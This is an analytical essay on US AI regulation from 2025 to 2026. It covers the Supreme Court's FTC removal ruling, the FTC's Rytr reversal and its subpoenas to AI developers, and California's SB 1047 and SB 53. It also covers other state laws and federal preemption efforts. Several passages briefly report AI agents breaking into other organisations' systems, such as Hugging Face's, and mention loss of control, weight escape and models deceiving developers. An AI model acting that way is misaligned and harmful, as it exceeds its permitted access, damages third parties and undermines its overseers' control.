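These arrangements slowed policy changes but did not prevent them. The president can name any sitting commissioner as chair, and the outgoing chair customarily resigns. The new president's party can therefore gain a majority within months and vote to reverse earlier decisions.

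### The February order and the March dismissals

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which required independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the White House budget office for review, as Cabinet departments already did. The order also barred their staff from advancing a reading of the law that contradicted the president or the Attorney General. It exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

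The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump took office. He named the Republican Andrew Ferguson as chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later. That left two commissioners from each party, and Trump had already chosen a nominee for the fifth seat. In March 2025, before the Senate had confirmed his nominee, he dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

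Slaughter sued and won in the district court. The appeals court refused to suspend her reinstatement because a 1935 Supreme Court precedent covered the same commission and statute. The Supreme Court then suspended her reinstatement while it considered the case, so Trump had practical control of the FTC for months before the final ruling. He had meanwhile dismissed dozens of officials from similar bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and members of at least eight agencies went to court.

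### The argument from accountability

The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump on 29 June 2026. The 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, also began with a dismissal from the FTC. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, because it regarded the FTC's work as mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and therefore outside the president's control.

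Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that description in 2026. He argued that the Constitution grants executive power to one president, that other officials help the president use it, and that the president cannot answer for their conduct without being able to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Roberts classed all three as executive power and concluded that the removal protection was unconstitutional. He wrote that little remained of *Humphrey's Executor* and that the Court was overruling what was left.

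Roberts's argument from accountability was that when one elected person controls the executive branch, voters know whom to reward for good decisions and whom to remove for bad ones. He argued that an official whom Congress shields from the president becomes more dependent on Congress, not neutral. He also argued that if Congress could protect the FTC's leaders, nothing would stop it from protecting the leaders of the Commerce Department, which houses the American testing institute.

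Sotomayor answered that Congress had been creating such commissions since 1887, with the cooperation of more than a dozen presidents. She thought the other safeguards would not work without removal protection, because a president could get around the party limit by firing every member of the opposing party and get around the long terms by ending them early. She gave the example of the FTC, where both had already happened. Her list of agencies now likely to lose their independence includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a possible model for regulating a dangerous technology. Roberts replied that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement lawful. The Court had struck down legislative vetoes in 1983 even though Congress had adopted nearly 300 of them.

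The accountability argument is strongest for decisions that voters notice. People choose a president based on the economy, wars and many other issues, and few will vote on whether the FTC enforced an order against an AI company. Sotomayor's argument is also weakened, because a commission whose members are protected from dismissal can still change course after an election. The better evidence for her side is that dismissals remove the people most likely to object in public.

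### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve differently from other independent agencies because it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. Sotomayor asked why that reasoning should cover only monetary policy.

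Accounts of *Cook* differ on how much it settled. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court voted 5–4 to let her stay in office while the lower courts resolved the dispute. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal. None of these readings could help an AI regulator much, because such an agency has no counterpart among the early national banks.

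### The commission's AI cases

In September 2024, under Khan, the FTC announced actions against five companies in a sweep it called Operation AI Comply. Three involved deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, was legally more ambitious. One of Rytr's services wrote customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commission approved an order banning the company from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews. Ferguson and another Republican, Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

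Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review its past orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the commission cancelled the Rytr order, with the company's consent. This was the first action under that review, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies mainly on a legal argument. It lists three situations in which supplying a tool can make a company responsible for a customer's deception: the company supplies deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the company knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive. The complaint against Rytr had not alleged that anyone published the reviews or that Rytr knew of any such use. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer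 to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the complaint's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and printers. The commission reasoned that without a violation, the order against Rytr could only burden innovation.

Ferguson and Holyoak had made this legal case for the reversal before Trump took office. The change of government gave their side control, and the dismissals removed the likely opposition. By December 2025, only two commissioners remained, both Republicans. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still been there and voted to keep the order, the vote would have been tied, at least until Trump and the Senate filled the fifth seat.

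In the Rytr decision, the new majority said it would still hold companies to account for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do. It cited an order the FTC had issued three days before Trump's inauguration against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Rules against false advertising survived, but the FTC retreated from holding a developer responsible for what customers might do with its product. That retreat matters for AI safety because much of the danger from frontier models comes from misuse by customers. The commission also removed some of its earlier guidance from its website. Wired reported in October 2025 that several blog posts on AI from Khan's time had disappeared.

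| FTC measure | Begun under | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rytr order | Khan | Cancelled in December 2025 |
| DoNotPay order | Khan | Cited as enforcement that would continue |
| Policy statement on AI accuracy | Ferguson | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Inquiry into AI developers | Ferguson | Subpoenas in October 2026 |

### From cancelled orders to subpoenas

Two days after the Supreme Court's ruling, the FTC voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to the FTC (2026), a company could be deceiving its customers if it distorts its system's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Ferguson said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, suggesting that the commission was already working closely with the White House.

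The FTC was carrying out an instruction from Trump. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) points out that the president's December 2025 order had given the commission 90 days to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that change the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The proposal came more than three months late.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. EFF argued that the statement would violate the right to free speech by making the commission the judge of which AI answers were accurate enough, and that a vague standard would let officials pressure developers informally. Earlier FTC work on AI had mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing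 AI Accuracy* (2026). A false claim about performance is usually easier to prove than an ideological motive for an answer.

The FTC then turned to safety incidents. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reported on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed the White House accord, that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* notes that the FTC had previously asked companies including Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI about the effects of chatbots on children. The new inquiry followed cases in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into those of the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

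In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages. The subpoenas covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the commission also reportedly planned to question senior executives. Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test leads to a real hack. This suggestion is compatible with his position on Rytr, because the developer runs the test itself.

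The FTC's subpoenas required developers to provide safety information, which no standing federal instruction had done since January 2025. But the FTC was acting under general consumer protection law, so it could look for broken promises or careless practices after the fact. It had no statute requiring developers to test models before release. Ferguson also sat on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation. The president could replace the person leading the inquiry if he wanted it to stop.

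### Civil servants with AI expertise

Commissioners, the testing institute and every department that uses AI rely on permanent staff. Most career civil servants have had legal protection against dismissal without cause. At the end of his first term, Trump introduced a plan to remove that protection from staff who influence policy. Biden revoked the plan in 2021, and his administration issued a rule in 2024 to make it harder to bring back. Trump revived the plan on his first day back in office in 2025.

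The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, proposed replacing Biden's rule in April 2025 and finished doing so in February 2026. Biden's rule had therefore delayed the plan by about a year. The agency estimated that the change would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the federal workforce, but it did not count AI staff separately. Officials who write AI guidance are more likely to fall into the new category than engineers who run tests.

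Staff cuts had a faster effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American infrastructure against hacking, shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025. In its May 2025 budget outline, the White House asked Congress to cut $491 million from CISA and $325 million from NIST. A later government can restore a job protection by issuing a new rule, but replacing lost specialists may take years when AI companies are hiring the same people.

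None of these changes depended on *Slaughter*, though the ruling may make further ones easier. Roberts did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers or career staff. Precedents going back to 1886 support some protection for them. But Sotomayor saw little in his reasoning that would exempt them, since many use some executive power. She noted that the government did not deny at the hearing that its argument extended to lower-ranking officers. The Congressional Research Service also lists civil service protection among the questions the ruling may have reopened.

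### What Congress could still give an AI regulator

Suppose Congress created a commission that could set safety standards for frontier models, investigate developers and fine them. Before 2026, Congress would probably have copied the FTC's structure, including its limits on the president's power to remove commissioners. After *Slaughter*, courts would almost certainly strike down those limits, because the commission would use the same powers that Roberts classed as executive. Congress could not fix this by redrafting the limits, since the Court based its objection on the Constitution.

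| Protection | Can Congress still enact it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause, for regulators who issue binding rules or sue | Almost certainly not | The Court treats these powers as the president's |
| Long fixed terms | Yes | The president can end them early |
| Party balance | Probably | The president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty |
| Senate confirmation | Yes | It affects who is appointed but not who stays |
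| Minimum number of members present | Yes | Dismissals can stop all work |
| More than a simple majority for decisions | Yes | It can block enforcement as well as repeal |
| Public comment and other required procedures | Yes | They do not compel enforcement |
| Removal protection in a body that only investigates and reports to Congress | Probably | It could not fine a developer or block a release |

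The Congressional Research Service suggests several of the surviving options, whose effects would depend heavily on their details. If a five-member AI commission could have at most three members from one party and needed four votes to pass or repeal a rule, the president's three members could not repeal one alone, even if the president dismissed the other two. But if the law required four fifths of the members taking part, two remaining commissioners could meet the threshold by agreeing with each other. To prevent this, Congress would have to specify a number of votes rather than a proportion.

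Even a fixed number would protect only the text of a rule. If the commission also needed four votes to bring a case, a president who opposed the rule could prevent all enforcement by dismissing two members. Congress could let a simple majority start cases and keep the higher threshold for weakening a rule, but the majority might choose not to bring any cases. Requiring a minimum number of members would also let a president block action through dismissals. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members left to decide cases.

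Congress has more freedom to protect an agency's head from removal if the agency has no power over companies. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A testing office that reported to Congress could probably have a director whom the president could not freely remove. The office could publish an alarming result even if the president objected, though it is uncertain how far it could compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Any action on the result would have to come from a separate agency under the president.

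Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring with Roberts, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. This is a problem for any stronger design, because legislators considering an AI regulator now know that presidents would control it. Those who distrust the current president, or the next one, have a reason to write the safety duties into the statute themselves and leave the commission less discretion. But Congress would then have to amend the law whenever changes in the technology made it outdated.

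### Presidential control can also strengthen regulation

William Humphrey's case began when Roosevelt, who wanted more regulation, removed him from the FTC to make room for a commissioner who would support the New Deal reforms. Humphrey had once called the agency "an instrument of oppression". The Court's reading of removal protection at the time therefore favoured an official who was hostile to his own agency's work. Gorsuch adds that Humphrey had close ties to timber companies that the FTC had investigated.

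A president elected on a promise of strict AI testing might likewise inherit commissioners who opposed it and whose terms had years to run. After *Slaughter* the president could dismiss them at once, although the Senate would still have to confirm their replacements. Roberts cited a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, then a law professor, wrote that shielding agencies from the president tends to give Congress more influence over them. She also described how Bill Clinton had used his authority over agencies to pursue an active regulatory programme. As a justice in 2026, she joined Sotomayor's dissent.

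The FTC's subpoenas give this argument some support, since a chairman the president could dismiss was investigating two of the largest American AI developers. But subpoenas are an early step, and investigations can close without any formal action. Presidential control also does not make a stricter policy last. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) predicts that agencies will change more with each election, because a new president can now remove their leaders immediately. A developer deciding whether to spend several years building a testing programme would have to consider that the next president could replace the regulators who had asked for it.

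## September 2024 to late 2026: the California veto and the contest over state laws

A president can dismiss federal regulators but cannot dismiss a governor or repeal a state law, so supporters of AI regulation had good reason to turn to the states after Trump revoked Biden's order. The most ambitious state measure, California's Senate Bill 1047, had already failed. The legislature passed the bill, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

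California had no change of government in 2024. Newsom, a Democrat, had been governor since 2019, and his party held large majorities in both houses. Five weeks before the election that returned Trump to the White House, he vetoed a bill that both houses had passed.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August he amended it on industry advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16. The Senate then approved it by 30 to 9, with more opposition than in May despite Wiener's concessions.

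The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

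Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

The first duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. It also had to write a safety protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and then follow it.

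Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained, a prohibition that Biden's order did not contain.

The bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance each year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The bill would also have required owners of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

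The attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for the next.

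A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the updated thresholds. The governor would have appointed five members, and all nine would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. A new governor could therefore have dismissed a majority of the board on taking office, though the Senate would have had to confirm the replacements. The main duties were more secure because the legislature had written them into the bill itself.

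### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large system and did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He wrote that any regulation should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

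The first objection is partly valid. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold as training became more efficient, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost requirement, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law. But that is a reason to cover more models, and Newsom was also worried about restricting innovation.

His point about high-risk settings fits rules on hiring or medical decisions better than it fits this bill, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

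Newsom also cited the US AI Safety Institute, which he said was developing guidance on national security risks. Nine months later the Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its mission. Newsom could not have predicted this in September 2024, but he knew that an election was five weeks away and that no statute established the institute.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house within 60 days, not counting joint recesses (California State Assembly, 2024). The 30 votes in the 40-member Senate were enough, but supporters in the 80-member Assembly were six votes short of the 54 they needed, and the veto stood.

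### SB 53, a year later

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its report, published in June 2025, the group recommended greater transparency and incident reporting, and compared what AI developers know about their own risks with what tobacco companies once knew and concealed about smoking.

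Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put some of these recommendations into law. The Senate first passed it 37 to 0, but he still had to narrow it. According to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

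The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

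Requiring a company to comply with its own framework gives its promises some legal force, which the White House commitments of 2023 lacked. In California, the attorney general can now sue a large developer that breaks its published framework. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Smaller companies that train frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The civil penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would face no fine under it.

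| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | California's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Baseline standards for all AI companies proposed |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | Company sets its own rules and must follow them | State standards proposed |
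| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with a published risk summary | Independent testing at all stages proposed |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the model | No duty | Shutdown plans and state power to order a shutdown proposed |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty | Laws on auditors signed, compulsory checks proposed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Wider reporting proposed |
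| Maximum fine | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | No reported change |
| Computing clusters | Owners must check some customers | No duty | No reported change |

This comparison casts doubt on whether Newsom's first objection explains the veto. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test limits the main duties to an even smaller group of companies. It also does not distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses. He may have thought a narrow scope more acceptable when the duties were lighter, but the bill he vetoed and the one he signed differed mostly in what they required.

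The veto left California with a narrower definition of a reportable incident. Under SB 53, developers must report theft of a model or loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own, an escape of its weights or a critical failure of controls, even if no harm resulted, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have qualified as a reportable incident more easily under SB 1047 than under SB 53.

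### The return of the vetoed provisions

Newsom began to reverse his position in September 2026. He signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reprinted as *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

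A week later he ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the law could require outside evaluators at AI companies and a "kill switch" for emergencies. He also asked for broader incident reporting that would include loss of control. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these measures were in the bill he had vetoed.

On 18 November, the governor's office proposed in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposed giving the state two powers that SB 1047 had not included, one to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and the other to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

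These proposals also show the limits of the September laws. SB 813 and AB 1405 organise the supply of auditors, but the governor's office still listed compulsory independent oversight as new. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, the first yearly audits would have been due in 2026. Unless a court or Congress had blocked the law, California would have had about a year of outside checks by December 2026, in a period when models became much more capable.

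The same governor had vetoed the provisions, signed a weaker law and then called for stronger ones, so changed circumstances must explain the shift. Newsom's order followed the attack on Hugging Face, similar incidents at Anthropic, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. State senator Christopher Cabaldon told CalMatters that in 2024 nobody could mention AI's risks without adding something about curing cancer. Newsom was also a likely presidential candidate in 2028, when voters might want to know what he had done about AI.

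Delay may have brought one advantage. Companies that endorse an audit law have less reason to fight it in court, and auditors who earn their living from it will have a reason to defend it. In Foster's model, this kind of policy feedback keeps laws in place. But the two companies endorsed the laws that set who may audit, and they may not support what the audits are later required to cover.

### New York, Illinois, Colorado and Virginia

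New York was still considering its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53. By September 2026 CalMatters was describing the New York and Illinois laws as similar to California's. According to the broadcaster WXXI News, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026.

Illinois went further than SB 53 on audits. SB 315 requires a company to implement its own safety framework and a third party to report each year on whether the company is complying with it. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed the bill and OpenAI preferred a narrower version, according to Ya Libnan.

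Colorado's 2024 law, SB24-205, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring, education and health care. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then repealed it and replaced it with a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Jared Polis was governor throughout, so this is another measure that failed without a change of government.

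In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him in January 2026, but she could not sign the bill unless the legislature passed it again. A veto therefore has a longer effect than rescinding an executive order, which the next president can reverse in a day.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

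Congress can displace state law by passing a federal law that conflicts with it or expressly forbids it, which lawyers call preemption. Trump's allies tried this first. In 2025 the Republicans' main budget bill contained a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) recounts. Supporters then tried to add similar language to the annual defence bill, but failed again after resistance from both parties.

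Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, which was enough to pass the budget bill but not to override state AI laws. Jones Walker, a law firm, infers only that senators agreed to leave state law in place for the time being, which seems right. A vote to remove one clause is weak evidence of whether the same senators would support a national law that set its own standards.

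Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, the same order that directed the Trade Commission to examine state laws on AI outputs. He argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would hold the industry back, and gave the attorney general, Pam Bondi, 30 days to set up a task force to challenge them. Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Her memorandum gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the president's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

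The order does not itself cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department evaluates state laws and refers those it considers too burdensome to the task force, which may then sue. The law stays in force unless a court rules against it. In the well-known cases where the federal government replaced state rules, such as those on airline prices and emissions from new cars, Congress had passed a statute. Phil Weiser, then Colorado's attorney general, told MS NOW in *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that the president had no independent authority to challenge state AI laws without a statute.

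According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, Bondi's memorandum said the task force could sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal regulations, or was otherwise illegal. The preemption argument is weak against SB 53 because there are no binding federal rules on frontier models. The administration had removed one of the more obvious grounds for preemption when it abandoned the proposed reporting rule and declined to replace it.

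Six days after Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending money on carrying it out. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would replace much of the states' regulation but still let them enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. That exception would probably not save SB 53, because it applies only to AI developers. Congress had not enacted the framework by November.

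### The lawsuits

The first test came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the state's law against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the arguments.

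xAI argued that the law would force it to change what its model Grok says, in violation of the right to free speech. It also relied on the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly burden trade across their borders even where Congress has passed no law. The Colorado act, it said, reached any system that affected a single resident, wherever the company had built it. The Justice Department made a separate claim under the Equal Protection Clause. The act exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department argued that this authorised discrimination by race and sex.

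Colorado then repealed the act that xAI and the department wanted the court to block. The lawsuit may have encouraged the repeal, but the legislature had already postponed the act once, so pressure within the state was probably enough on its own. The administration continued its campaign after the repeal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal still singled out the repealed Colorado law.

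In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the federal government's views, but did not join the case as a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department created another task force in November to coordinate its civil and criminal cases involving AI. Jones Walker still counted the earlier litigation task force among the administration's tools that month.

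Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case concerned a frontier safety law, so they give only indirect evidence about how SB 53 would fare. The equal protection argument does not obviously apply, since SB 53 does not deal with race, sex or any similar category. The other two arguments could apply. A developer could claim that the duty to publish a safety framework compels it to speak, and xAI made a similar complaint about Colorado's disclosure rules. It could also claim that California is regulating models built and sold elsewhere. California could answer that SB 53 lets each company describe its own methods and redact trade secrets, and so burdens companies less than a law that dictates how their models must behave.

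### State law as insurance against a federal reversal

Supporters of state regulation can argue that state safeguards remain if a new president cancels federal ones. SB 53 partly supports this. Biden's Commerce Department never finished its rule on quarterly reports from developers, but since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to send California regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. The two measures use the same computing threshold. Trump cannot end California's requirement by revoking an order, as he could with the federal effort.

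The replacement is incomplete, however. The companies send their reports to California's emergency office, which may pass incident reports to the federal government but has no power under SB 53 to test a model. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. SB 53 would therefore offer little protection if the military used a frontier model recklessly.

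One clause in SB 53 is designed to handle changes in federal policy. The emergency office may accept a federal rule or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. It must withdraw acceptance if the federal standard no longer qualifies. A company could therefore report only to the federal government under one president, but would have to return to California's system if the next president weakened the federal standard too far.

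Both SB 1047 and SB 53 also state that they do not apply where federal law preempts them. This clause concedes little, because the US Constitution already puts valid federal law above state law. State laws therefore provide no insurance against a hostile president who also has enough votes in Congress. In 2025 Trump lost the vote on the moratorium despite having majorities in both houses. The National Law Review (2026) expected preemption to become far less likely once Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027.

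The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that a state AI law can become national regulation in practice, because a developer will rarely build a separate model for each state. Most of the people affected by a law passed in Sacramento or Denver had no vote there. This national reach is also what makes state laws useful as insurance. The objection is strongest against rules that change the model itself, such as a ban on release, and weaker against a duty to publish documents, which leaves other states free to set their own policy and gives their residents information they can use too.

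A state can also repeal its own law or fail to enforce it. Colorado's legislature repealed its act before anyone had to comply. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so an attorney general who disliked the law could bring no cases. Jones Walker notes that new attorneys general will take office in several states, including Colorado and Texas, and will bring different priorities to the same statutes. The public will get its first official evidence on incidents in California after 1 January 2027, when the emergency office must start publishing yearly summaries that omit company names.

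The insurance is also concentrated in a few states. California, Illinois and Massachusetts, the three states that Axios described as leading on AI regulation in 2026, all had Democratic governors. This may matter less for the largest developers, since Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, but regulating them then depends heavily on one state's politics.

### California's next governor

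Xavier Becerra won the November 2026 election to succeed Newsom, a fellow Democrat, and takes office in January 2027. This will be a change of government within the same party. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that during the campaign his spokesman promised that Becerra would enforce existing AI safety laws and strengthen standards as the technology developed, but would not say whether he supported kill switches or outside monitoring. Becerra had support from both sides of the debate over AI regulation, with money from Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, and an endorsement from the state Chamber of Commerce.

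His Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, called the kill switch "a gimmick". He also said he would treat AI risks as an urgent priority and convene a panel of experts, as Newsom had.

Becerra became much more specific after he won. He called Newsom's November report a starting point and said he would move quickly to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). That list covers most of what SB 53 lacks, but he gave no thresholds or penalties, and a bill can lose much on those points through amendment, as SB 53 did.

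On 1 December Newsom said he would sign another executive order the following week. It would direct agencies to prepare for safety laws that four legislators had drafted but the legislature had not yet passed. Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney had proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Newsom denied that he was trying to influence his successor.

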